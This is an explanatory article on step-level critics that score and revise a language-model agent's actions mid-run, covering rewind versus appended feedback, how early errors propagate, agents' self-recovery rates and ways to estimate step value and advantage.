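# Step-level critics that revise a language-model agent's actions during a run

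## What does a step-level critic do during an agent's run?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task in steps. At each step, the model writes an action, such as a search query or a click on a web page, and the environment returns an observation, such as the search results or the new state of the page. A run, which many papers call a trajectory or a rollout, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A step-level critic is a second model, or the same model under a different prompt, that judges individual actions during the run. When it judges an action to be poor, the software around the agent either makes the agent redo the action or sends it a message about the problem. The aim is to catch a mistake before later steps build on it. Critics produced large gains in some experiments from 2026, but in others agents did worse with an accurate critic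 than with none.

### The agent loop

The usual design goes back to a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues set out in *ReAct* (2022). The model alternates between thoughts, which are free text with no effect on the environment, and actions, each of which brings back an observation. All of this accumulates in the context, the text that the model reads before it writes its next action. If Cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ the action and oₜ the observation, then the next context is

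Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where ⊕ means adding to the end. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed calls, almost every agent framework implements this formula literally. The software copies the action into the context word for word, together with whatever the environment printed in reply, and it does so for failed actions too.

Nothing in the agent's loop checks whether a step was good before the next one starts. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a household game. The agent had to find a knife, saw a butter knife, and wrote down the thought that it had found a knife. It then tried to pick up "knife 1", which did not exist. The game replied that nothing happened, but the false thought stayed in the context.

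*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) provides a fuller example with an invented search question that asks for the city where Cedar Museum's founder was born. The agent needs two passages to answer it, one that identifies the founder as Mara Lin and one that gives her birthplace as Bellhaven. Suppose the agent starts with a vague query, "Cedar Museum history", and the top result is an article about the museum's first director, Tomas Reed, who opened the building to the public. The agent mistakes Reed for the founder, so its second query, though otherwise sound, is about the wrong man. It reads that Reed was born in Halford and answers "Halford".

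Weak searches of this kind were a source of failure in early agents. When Yao and colleagues read 50 failed runs on a question-answering test, they attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, and observed that the agent then struggled to recover. They used PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, so the percentage is weak evidence about current agents. It is a separate empirical question whether a bad observation also makes the agent reason worse afterwards, beyond pointing it in the wrong direction.

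### Score, critique and response

The critic scores the action, explains what is wrong with it, and triggers a response. The critic in *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does all three. On search tasks, it reads the question, the history of the run, the latest query and the documents retrieved. It returns an integer score from 0 to 10 and a written analysis, and it can add better search terms with the reasoning behind them. For the query "Cedar Museum history", it might give a 2, point out that the article is about a director and doesn't mention a founder, and suggest "Cedar Museum founder".

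The critic uses an action's score to decide whether to intervene. Gao and colleagues set the intervention threshold at 3, so the critic responds to any action that scores 3 or lower and leaves other actions unchanged.

Yang, Ye and colleagues argue in *The Lighthouse of Language* (2025) that written critiques matter because numeric scores can rank actions but don't show the agent what to try next. Their critic comments on whether an action contributes to the task, whether the environment allows it and whether it wastes steps. It then assigns one of five grades, from "Excellent" to "Very Poor", and suggests a revision.

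Many critics do only part of this. The critic that Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Intervention Paradox* gives the probability that the run will fail, without an explanation, and the system intervenes when that probability exceeds 0.6. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that writes analysis and advice but gives no score. In their main tests, the agent chooses when to call this critic as a tool, up to three times per run. These critics differ enough that a result for one kind may not apply to another.

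### Rewind and appended feedback

Once the critic has objected to an action, there are two main ways to respond.

A rewind undoes the action and its observation so that the agent can take the step again. In the museum example, the software removes the vague query and the article about Reed from the context. It then shows the agent, or a separate model that does the rewriting, the original query along with the score and the critique, and asks for a new version. Producing that new version is called refinement. If a′ₜ is the refined action and o′ₜ the observation it brings, the agent continues from

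Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (a′ₜ, o′ₜ)

and Tomas Reed appears nowhere in it. Gao and colleagues go further and instruct the model to write the refined step as if it were acting for the first time, without mentioning the critic, so the context holds no trace of the correction. Other designs leave some trace. The GA-Rollback system of Li and colleagues can go back several steps when the critic finds that the error began earlier, and it keeps a note of past mistakes in the prompt so that the agent does not repeat them.

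Appended feedback leaves the action in place and adds a message fₜ after it:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ) ⊕ fₜ

The agent now has to weigh the article about Reed against the message below it, which explains that Reed was the director. Such messages vary in detail and in how the agent must respond. In the experiments of Vasudev and colleagues, the message is only a warning that the critic predicts a high likelihood of failure. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system for data-science agents, lists each problem with its importance and a suggested fix. The agent must respond in its next step, either by taking the suggested action or by stating in one line why it does not apply yet.

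Only rewinding needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. Rewinding a web search takes almost no work, because a query changes nothing in the world and the software only has to delete some text. A household simulator takes more work. GA-Rollback resets the game and replays the earlier actions in order until just before the mistake, which works as long as the same actions always lead to the same state. No system can rewind an email that has already been sent. Appended feedback changes only what the agent reads, so it doesn't need an environment that can return to an earlier state, although the critic that writes the feedback may need one. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, for example, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that checks the run inside a copy of the environment, restored to the current step, before writing to the agent.

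A critic can also refine actions without undoing them by judging them before they take effect. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a checker that examines each proposed action and has the agent write another if an error seems likely. In Yang and colleagues' system, the agent drafts five candidate actions, the critic comments on each, and only the final refined action reaches the environment. Gao and colleagues' critic also judges an action without seeing its result when the environment is irreversible. The drawback is that the critic can miss problems that only the result would reveal, as when a reasonable-looking query such as "Cedar Museum history" returns unhelpful results.

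### Other places to put the judgement

A critic can wait to intervene until the agent has finished. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, offers an experimental critic that does this. According to its documentation, the critic computes scores throughout the run, but refinement begins only when the agent declares the task complete. If the predicted chance of success is then below 60%, or the critic is at least 75% confident of a specific defect such as insufficient testing, the software prompts the agent to review its work, by default up to three times. In the museum example, this kind of critic would first intervene after the agent had run two searches and answered "Halford". The agent would then have to work out which search went wrong.

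Another option is to run the agent several times on the same question and choose among the finished runs, by a critic's score or by majority vote. Vasudev and colleagues cite as an advantage that this cannot derail a run, since it never intervenes in one. But it can only choose from the answers the agent produced, so it cannot help if every run starts with the vague query and ends in Halford.

Feedback can also pass between attempts. In *DENSE* (2026), a model analyses a completed run and writes feedback for a second one, which starts in a new environment with a fresh context. Only the feedback carries over, so this resembles a rewind to the start. It removes the misleading article but also discards any good work the agent did, and the second attempt requires another full run.

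### History

Step-level intervention combines components from work published in 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on 800,000 human labels for single steps in solutions to mathematics problems. It multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct to score the whole solution, and used that score to pick the best of many finished solutions. It did not revise faulty steps, and the model received no feedback from an environment. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model criticised and rewrote its own draft, but the draft was a whole text or piece of code rather than a sequence of actions. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) added outside evidence by letting the model check its answer with a search engine or a code interpreter. This could well expose a wrong answer, but only once the answer was complete.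 *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended feedback to agents acting in an environment. The agent reflects on a failed attempt, the environment resets, and a new attempt begins. Step-level intervention applies the score, the critique and the outside evidence earlier, to a single action before the agent takes the next one.

### The test environments

Six test environments recur in the experiments on this question:

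- **ALFWorld** is a household simulated in text, where the agent opens drawers, heats food or cleans objects to reach a goal. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, defined six types of task and set aside 134 games in rooms that do not occur in training.
- **HotPotQA** contains about 113,000 questions whose answers require combining several Wikipedia articles, much like the museum question.
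- **GAIA** poses 450 questions for general-purpose assistants. Each has one unambiguous answer, and finding it can take web browsing, other tools, or the reading of images.
- **WebWalkerQA** has 680 questions in English and Chinese that send the agent navigating through websites.
- **AppWorld** asks the agent to write code that operates simulated apps, and automatic tests check the state in which it leaves them.
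- **WebShop** is a simulated online store with over a million real products. The agent has to buy one that fits an instruction, and its score, from 0 to 1, reflects how well the purchase matches.

Rewinding is fairly easy in all of these, because they are either simulations or consist mostly of looking things up. Results from them are therefore weaker evidence about agents whose actions have lasting effects.

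Even when an action is easy to rewind, it isn't always clear that the critic should do so. In the museum example, redoing the first query would probably save the run, but the agent might also have read the article, noticed that Reed was only the director, and searched again without help. Researchers call this self-recovery, and when the agent would have recovered anyway, the intervention gains nothing. The second query is harder to judge because it is well formed but leads straight to the wrong city. A critic that objects too readily will also sometimes make the agent replace a sound action with a worse one. So a system that can score and redo any action still needs a way to decide which actions the agent should revise.

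## Do early mistakes make later steps worse?

The case for redoing an action mid-run depends on how a mistake affects later steps. Gao and colleagues describe a "vicious circle" in which a poor action produces a poor observation that stays in the context. This leads the agent to choose a worse next action, which produces another poor observation. If runs go this way, a critic should step in at the first mistake, because every further step makes recovery harder.

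The claim combines two effects. The first is that the agent lacks correct information. In the museum example, it has still not seen the founder's name, so even a careful agent would need another search to recover. The second is that the agent reasons less well, as errors in the context might lead it to make mistakes even on steps for which it has everything it needs. The first effect ends when the agent finds the right article, but the second could last as long as the bad text stays in the context, which would be a reason to delete the text as well as correct it.

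### A test with two search engines

Gao and colleagues conclude that a noisy context degrades reasoning, especially in weaker models. They tested this on two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Each model answered questions from three sets (Bamboogle, Frames and WebWalkerQA), once with the commercial search engine You and once with a noisier local retriever over a copy of Wikipedia. Both models had lower average accuracy with the local retriever, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell more.

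That conclusion is hard to draw from this experiment alone. The local retriever changes which facts the agent can find as well as how much irrelevant text it reads. WebWalkerQA's questions are about the contents of particular websites, and many of the answers are probably not in Wikipedia, so a model would score lower even if its reasoning stayed intact. The noise is also present at every step, whatever the agent does, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one early mistake. The larger drop for Qwen3-8B is consistent with the vicious circle, but it could also occur because a weaker model writes vague queries that only a good search engine can handle.

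### Models that read their own errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test, in which they gave the model all the information it needed and varied only the errors in its context. The model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

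Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Accuracy also dropped somewhat with an error-free history, so part of the decline came from context length alone. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 showed almost none of this length effect, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They tentatively suggest that it occurs because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of errors, another error is likely.

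Thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Accuracy for the Qwen3 thinking models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, which may be why the errors did no harm. A search agent can't ignore its earlier steps so easily, because it has to use what it found in them. For the models that don't think first, telling them to check their own answers helped only partly, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect.

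Later work suggests that thinking is only a partial defence. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two wrong solutions to it, and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. On 653 arithmetic puzzles, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 76% with no prior solution to 33% with one wrong solution and 23% with two. Stronger models lost much less. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution changed GPT-5's accuracy by +1 to −6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0 to −4. Newer models may well do better still.

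Cheng and colleagues also tried telling the open-weight models that the draft was wrong. Most models still did substantially worse than with no draft, and on the puzzles their new solutions still resembled the wrong one in structure. Appended feedback may have the same problem, because it also leaves the mistake in place. But a complete wrong solution to the same problem probably misleads a model more than one irrelevant search result does, so the size of these losses may not carry over to agents.

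The evidence on strong models is mixed. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the context reduced performance by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for a group of models that includes GPT 4.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These mistakes included wrong suggestions from users as well as the model's own uncorrected errors, so some of the loss may come from deference to the user. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) looked at conversations in which a user reveals a mathematics problem piece by piece. Models do worse this way than when they see the whole problem at once, and deleting their earlier replies recovered part of the difference.

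### One bad step in an agent's run

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed one observation per run in ALFWorld, a simulated household, without changing the household itself. About a quarter of the way through each run, the agent (Qwen3-14B) saw the observation from two actions earlier instead of the current one. Its success rate on 75 tasks fell from 81.3% to 60.0%. When the agent saw just a notice that the observation was unavailable, the rate fell to 72.0%. False information therefore seems to do more damage than missing information, although the two conditions differ by only nine runs.

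This is the most direct evidence that one bad observation early in a run can make an agent fail, though most of the affected runs still succeeded. It doesn't separate the two effects, because the agent both lacked the correct observation and had a false one in its context. The researchers also introduced the error themselves, whereas in the vicious circle the agent's own action produces it.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument of an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, so that an agent asking for the weather in London might receive the weather in Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs a correct answer became a wrong one, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. So the mistake spread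 mostly because the agent failed to notice it, which can happen without any decline in reasoning. The seven models were old ones, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and o3-mini, and current agents might notice more of these mistakes. The test software also often ended a run before executing the agent's call.

Some evidence suggests that a record of past mistakes harms an agent's performance, apart from the effects of those mistakes on the environment. In *Recovery-Bench*, Letta (2025), a company that makes context-management software for agents, started agents in the environments left by earlier failed runs. The agents performed worst when they could also read the full history of actions from those runs. The paper also reports that a model's performance from a fresh start is a poor predictor of how well it recovers from a failed run. GPT-5 did relatively badly on fresh terminal tasks but significantly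 better when it had to recover from another agent's failure.

### How often agents recover without help

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that agents often recover from errors without help, so an early mistake does not reliably make later steps worse. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs with 1,403 errors. Most of the runs come from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate browsers and desktop applications through the screen, and the rest come from tasks on websites. Two language models produced initial labels for where each error began and whether the agent resolved it, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as self-recovered if a later observation showed that the agent had removed it or worked around it.

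In one run, an agent looking up a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar after clicking it instead of the departure field. It identified the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on OSWorld and 32.8% on the web tasks. Recovery took a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web, although the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents usually recognised an error within about one step, but the time they needed to correct it varied more. In 172 of the 725 self-recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error, and the problem went away as it carried on.

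How often an agent recovers from its errors depends a good deal on the model. On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The gap between the two Claude models stayed about as large when Duan and colleagues compared only tasks on which all three models had made errors. The gap between OSWorld and the web tasks is harder to interpret because all the web runs used GPT-5 in a different agent framework, and their records lacked screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to confirm.

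Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. The first figure is the opposite of what we would expect if early mistakes always made later steps worse. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what it learned from the first recovery, but some types of error may also be easy to fix every time.

Self-recovery was also correlated with completing the whole task. In the 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These percentages don't measure the effect of recovery, because Duan and colleagues only observed the runs, and an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely. Completion may be slightly lower with partial recovery than with none because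 partial recovery requires at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one. Some errors evidently did not matter much, since agents completed a fifth of the runs in which they fixed nothing.

### A two-state calculation

A small calculation shows how mistakes can be damaging and self-recovery common at the same time. Suppose a run is either on track or in an error state. At each step, an agent that is on track makes an error with probability p, and an agent in an error state recovers with probability q. I​f eₜ is the chance of being in the error state at step t, then

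eₜ₊₁ = eₜ(1 − q) + (1 − eₜ)p

If p is 0.05, an illustrative value, and the agent never recovers from errors, a 20-step run has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of staying error-free. Sinha and colleagues also assume no recovery when they calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. By their formula, ln(0.5)/ln(0.95), an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 13 steps. They present this as a simplification because it treats every error as fatal.

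If the agent can recover from errors, the share of steps in the error state settles at p/(p + q). The table also gives the share when a critic raises q by 0.3, generously assuming that the critic never disrupts a run that is on track.

| Chance of self-recovery per step (q) | Average length of an error | Steps in error state, no critic | Steps in error state, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 steps | 14% | 8% |
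| 0.1 | 10 steps | 33% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 50% | 12.5% |

The same critic removes about 7 percentage points of error when q is 0.3 and 37.5 points when q is 0.05, so intervention helps most when the agent is unlikely to recover alone. When q is 0.3, the benefit is small enough that even a little harm from the critic could cancel it.

ReInBench suggests that q, the chance of recovering from an error at each step, varies between errors. A median recovery time of two steps corresponds to a q of about 0.3, since 0.7² is roughly one half. If every error had that q, fewer than 3% would last more than ten steps, but on OSWorld the agent never recovered from 45% of errors during the run. Some of those occurred too late for the agent to have time. The rest look like a different kind of error, with q close to zero. If 45% of errors were permanent and p, the chance of an error at each step,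 were 0.05, roughly a third of 20-step runs would contain at least one permanent error.

Self-conditioning raises p, the chance of a new error at each step. If mistakes left in the context double p from 0.05 to 0.1, the share of steps in the error state rises from 14% to 25% when q is 0.3, and from 50% to 67% when q is 0.05. Nobody has measured this increase well for agents. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, estimated something close to it with a related model, in which a failed attempt contaminates the context of the next one. A coding agent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, compared with the 98.6% expected within three if attempts were independent. Yang infers that the chance of an error per step rose sevenfold after a failure, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

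That estimate is weak evidence of contamination, because the tasks an agent fails at first are also the harder ones, and it would often fail them again with a clean context. In Yang's data, another coding agent started every attempt afresh, so no contamination was possible, yet it solved only 49.5% of tasks within five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 86.7%.

Hard tasks also complicate the advice to intervene where q is low. If an agent fails to recover because it lacks the knowledge or skill that a step requires, a second try may be no better than the first. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment that gives some reason for optimism. The agent EvoCUA-32B retried OSWorld tasks it had failed, resuming from an earlier point in the failed run. Resuming one step before the error worked better than starting the task over, and so did resuming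 from a random past step. Part of the advantage therefore probably comes from keeping the good earlier work, even if the restart point is not exact.

To use these findings during a run, a critic would have to tell whether an error will last when it happens. Duan and colleagues tried to predict this from the agent's few most recent steps.

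## How does a critic score an action?

A critic can predict whether an error will last, but its score can also estimate whether the action was correct, how likely the run is to succeed, how the action compares with others the agent could have taken, or how much an intervention would help. These estimates often differ, so interpreting a low score requires knowing which one the critic produces.

### Four quantities

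Whether an action is correct depends only on the action and what the agent knew when it acted. Let cₜ be 1 if action aₜ is correct and 0 otherwise.

Value is the chance that the run succeeds from its current position. If Y is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the value is

V(Cₜ) = Pr(Y = 1 | Cₜ)

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a position for a particular agent with a particular number of steps left. The same position would have a higher value for a stronger agent.

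Advantage compares the action with what the agent usually does. If Q(Cₜ, aₜ) is the chance of success once the agent has chosen aₜ, the advantage is

A(Cₜ, aₜ) = Q(Cₜ, aₜ) − V(Cₜ)

V(Cₜ) averages over all the actions the agent might have chosen, so a negative advantage means this action is worse than the agent's average action. After the observation arrives, the change in value, V(Cₜ₊₁) − V(Cₜ), gives the same comparison with the action's result included.

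The gain from intervening is the difference between the chance of success with an intervention, V′ₜ, and the chance without one:

Gₜ = V′ₜ − V(Cₜ₊₁)

If the intervention only rewinds the agent and lets it try again without guidance, V′ₜ approximately equals V(Cₜ), apart from the time lost, and the gain is the drop in value that the action caused. A critique can raise V′ₜ above this level, or lower it if the critique misleads the agent.

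The museum question shows how these quantities can differ. Suppose the agent has ten steps. In one run, as before, it starts with the vague query and then searches for the birthplace of Reed, the wrong man. In another run, it spends eight steps on Reed before searching for "Cedar Museum founder". That query is right, but the agent needs two more steps, one to look up the founder's birthplace and one to answer, and has only one left. The probabilities below are invented.

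| Action | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Change in value | Value if redone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague query, step 1 | Clumsy | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.03 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| Query about Reed, step 2 | No | 0.82 | 0.30 | −0.52 | 0.78 | +0.48 |
| Query about the founder, step 9 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Only the query about Reed is clearly worth redoing. A critic that looks for faulty actions would flag both queries in the first run, although the agent would usually recover from the vague one on its own. If the refined query were slightly worse than expected and left a value of 0.80, redoing it would do harm. A critic that intervenes whenever the value is below 0.5 would leave the vague query alone, but it would redo the correct query in the second run, where nothing can help.

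### Judging whether a step is correct

The simplest way to get a score is to ask a language model for one. This takes no training data and one model call per step, though each call reads a context that grows as the run goes on. Gao and colleagues' system gets its 0-to-10 rating from a prompted critic like this. Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025) object in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic* that such ratings can be unstable because they shift with the instructions and examples in the prompt.

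The prompt also has to define what counts as correct, and researchers disagree about this. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as a mistake only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. By this definition, the mistake is the conclusion that Reed was the founder. The vague museum query probably isn't a mistake, because it only gathers information.

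*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three labels: +1 for a step that makes progress, 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, and −1 for a wrong or harmful one. The vague query would probably get a 0. A step that depends on an earlier mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects it, so a well-formed query about Reed's birthplace counts as wrong.

Training a model on human labels can work better than prompting it, but the labels take a lot of work to produce. Fan and colleagues had two people with computer science degrees label each of 8,509 steps. Training a model on 800 of the labelled runs raised its accuracy on the remaining 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

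### Estimating the chance of success

A critic can learn to estimate value from finished runs, without anyone labelling individual steps. Each step gets the outcome of its run as its label, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and a classifier learns to predict that outcome from the context so far. Many good steps in failed runs get a 0, but that isn't an error if the aim is to estimate value. With enough data, the best prediction for a given context is the share of similar runs that succeeded. The method needs many runs with known outcomes, ideally from the agent the critic will supervise. After training, it needs only one pass through the classifier per step, and the classifier can be small.

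Monte Carlo estimation measures value more directly. The software returns to a given step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and averages the results. An early use with language-model agents was IPR, a training method that Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) set out in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. For an action before the last step of the run, they calculated

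r(Cₜ, aₜ) = (1/N) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

where Rᵢ is the final reward of the i-th continuation and N is 5. In WebShop, the simulated online store, these estimates ranked pairs of actions in the same order as a hand-written scoring rule up to 82% of the time. The test used pairs whose estimates differed by more than 0.35, so closer pairs would probably be harder to rank.

Five continuations give a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.5 and outcomes are pass or fail, the standard error is about 0.22. The software would need many more continuations to tell a value of 0.85 from one of 0.82, as in the example of the vague museum query. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 0.015, half the difference itself, would take more than 1,200 continuations from each position.

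That rules out Monte Carlo estimation for most live critics, but its scores can be used to train a faster critic. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 actions scored this way. On WebShop, agents reached an average reward of 67.4 when trained without step scores, 68.9 with the model's scores and 71.3 with the Monte Carlo scores, so the model provided less than half of the benefit of Monte Carlo scoring.

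Monte Carlo estimation, like a rewind, needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), a paper on scoring agents without repeated runs, points out that this rules out the method for agents whose actions are irreversible, the agents that most need a critic. Even a software environment can be hard to restore. Shen and colleagues re-executed coding agents' recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared every observation with the original. They could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs because the others printed output that changed each time.

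For the runs they could reproduce, Shen and colleagues had the agent continue from various steps, 331 times per failed run on average. They then asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps the models marked, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. It also did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator marked, so poor judgement by the models can't be the whole explanation. Some of the marked steps came after the run was already lost, like the ninth step in the museum example. Others may have caused small drops that the test missed, since it used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step. Still, the result suggests that a critic can correctly identify a mistake but misjudge how much it lowers the agent's chance of success, which also affects the choice of where to intervene.

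### Comparing possible actions

When the agent drafts several actions from the same position, V(Cₜ) is the same for all of them, so ranking the drafts by Q, the chance of success after each action, gives the same order as ranking them by advantage.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, trained a critic for this purpose with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible runs, and at each branch it follows the step s with the highest

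V(s) + √(η ln N(p) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the average result of the runs that passed through s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, p is the step before s, and η sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited branches. At the end of the chosen path, the agent proposes several new actions and plays them out, and the search updates the averages along the path. Unlike plain Monte Carlo estimation, the search focuses mostly on promising actions.

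The search is too short to give accurate values, so Zhai and colleagues used it only to form pairs. At each step of the best run in the tree, they paired the action taken with the lowest-scoring alternative and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to prefer the former. The model's score for an action is

β log(π_new(a | C) / π_old(a | C))

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the model gives the action before and after training, and β is a constant. The training used 1,824 instructions from WebShop or 1,000 questions from HotPotQA, and the search needed an environment that could branch. During a run, the critic only has to score a few drafts, and nothing needs to be undone. It raised the results of Phi-3-mini, a small and fairly weak agent, by 103% on WebShop and 75% on HotPotQA. Because the model learned from comparisons, its scores identify the best draft but don't show whether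 that draft is good enough.

LAC, the method of Dong and colleagues, needs no outcome labels. For each draft action, a language model imagines the next several steps. The critic then reads the probabilities that the model gives to the words "GOOD" and "BAD" as its next output, and computes

L(Cₜ, aₜ) = log(P(GOOD) / P(BAD))

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, L is log 4, or about 1.39. To choose an action, LAC multiplies the agent's probability for each draft by exp(αL), where α sets how much weight the critic gets. Suppose α is 1 and the agent gives two drafts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the critic gives them success chances of 0.3 and 0.8. The products are 0.30 and 1.20, so LAC chooses the second draft.

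LAC must generate an imagined future for every draft at every step, and it needs access to the model's word probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Dong and colleagues found that 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with LAC could outperform a plain GPT-4 agent on several tasks. But L reflects the model's belief about success, so it estimates the actual chance well only if both the imagined future and that belief are accurate.

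Other critics combine these ideas. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to predict Q and also accounts for how successive steps build on each other. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives an advantage score from an agent's earlier reinforcement learning, which avoids training a separate critic for each task.

None of these scores includes the effect of the intervention. Researchers can measure this effect by continuing from the same step many times, both with and without the intervention, and comparing the success rates. Shen and colleagues do this for one simple intervention, a complete restart. They subtract V(Cₜ₊₁) from the share of fresh runs that succeed within the number of steps left. The result applies only to restarts, so a different critique or way of refining the action would need its own measurement.

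### Scoring before or after the observation

A critic that scores an action before the agent executes it has to estimate Q, which averages over everything the environment might return. A critic that scores the action after execution can estimate V(Cₜ₊₁) from what the environment returned. The later score uses more information, but it comes too late to prevent any damage the action caused.

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to train agents that operate websites through the screen. The critic scores proposed actions without seeing their results, because the software doesn't execute the actions being scored. It receives the task, the earlier actions, the agent's latest thought and the proposed action, along with a screenshot on which a red mark shows where the action would click. The prompt tells the critic to describe the screen, check that the mark is on the intended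 element, predict what would happen, and decide whether that would advance the task, before giving a single yes or no as the score.

This verdict mixes correctness with something closer to advantage. The prompt requires the critic to reject actions that click in the wrong place or assume something not on the screen, but also to reject an action if a strictly better alternative exists.

He and colleagues did not compare the critic's verdicts with human labels, so its accuracy is unknown. They offer indirect evidence from the agents it helped to train. On the web test WebVoyager, an untrained agent succeeded on 27.5% of tasks. Training with rewards for matching a known correct action raised this to 34.7%, and training with the critic raised it to 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the model behind the critic. GPT-5 mini approved about half of the actions, while Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%.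 This difference mattered little in training, which compares actions from the same position, so a uniformly lenient critic still rewards the better ones. A live critic with a fixed threshold would intervene much more often with GPT-5 mini than with Qwen3-VL-4B.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), which has 346 human labels for steps in computer-use runs, gives some idea of how accurate such critics can be. A judge that combined several prompts and required their verdicts to match was right 81.7% of the time when it approved a step and 85.1% of the time when it rejected one.

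Some actions are hard to score even after the critic sees the observation. Fan and colleagues found that language models had particular trouble with neutral steps, and suggest that whether such a step is useful often depends on what the agent later does with the result.

### How well critics find faulty steps

Current models judge single steps fairly well but often can't find where a long run first went wrong. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 runs of question answering, web research and other tool use. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched the human annotators' labels on 81.6% of steps. It found the first faulty step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Qwen3-8B without thinking scored 57.1% and 40.7% on the same measures. Fan and colleagues also examined two models' errors closely and found that both approved too many steps.

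Mistakes are harder to find in longer runs. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from runs of 20 to 200 steps. The best of six judges, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures, found the exact faulty step in 52.7% of all runs on another benchmark, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

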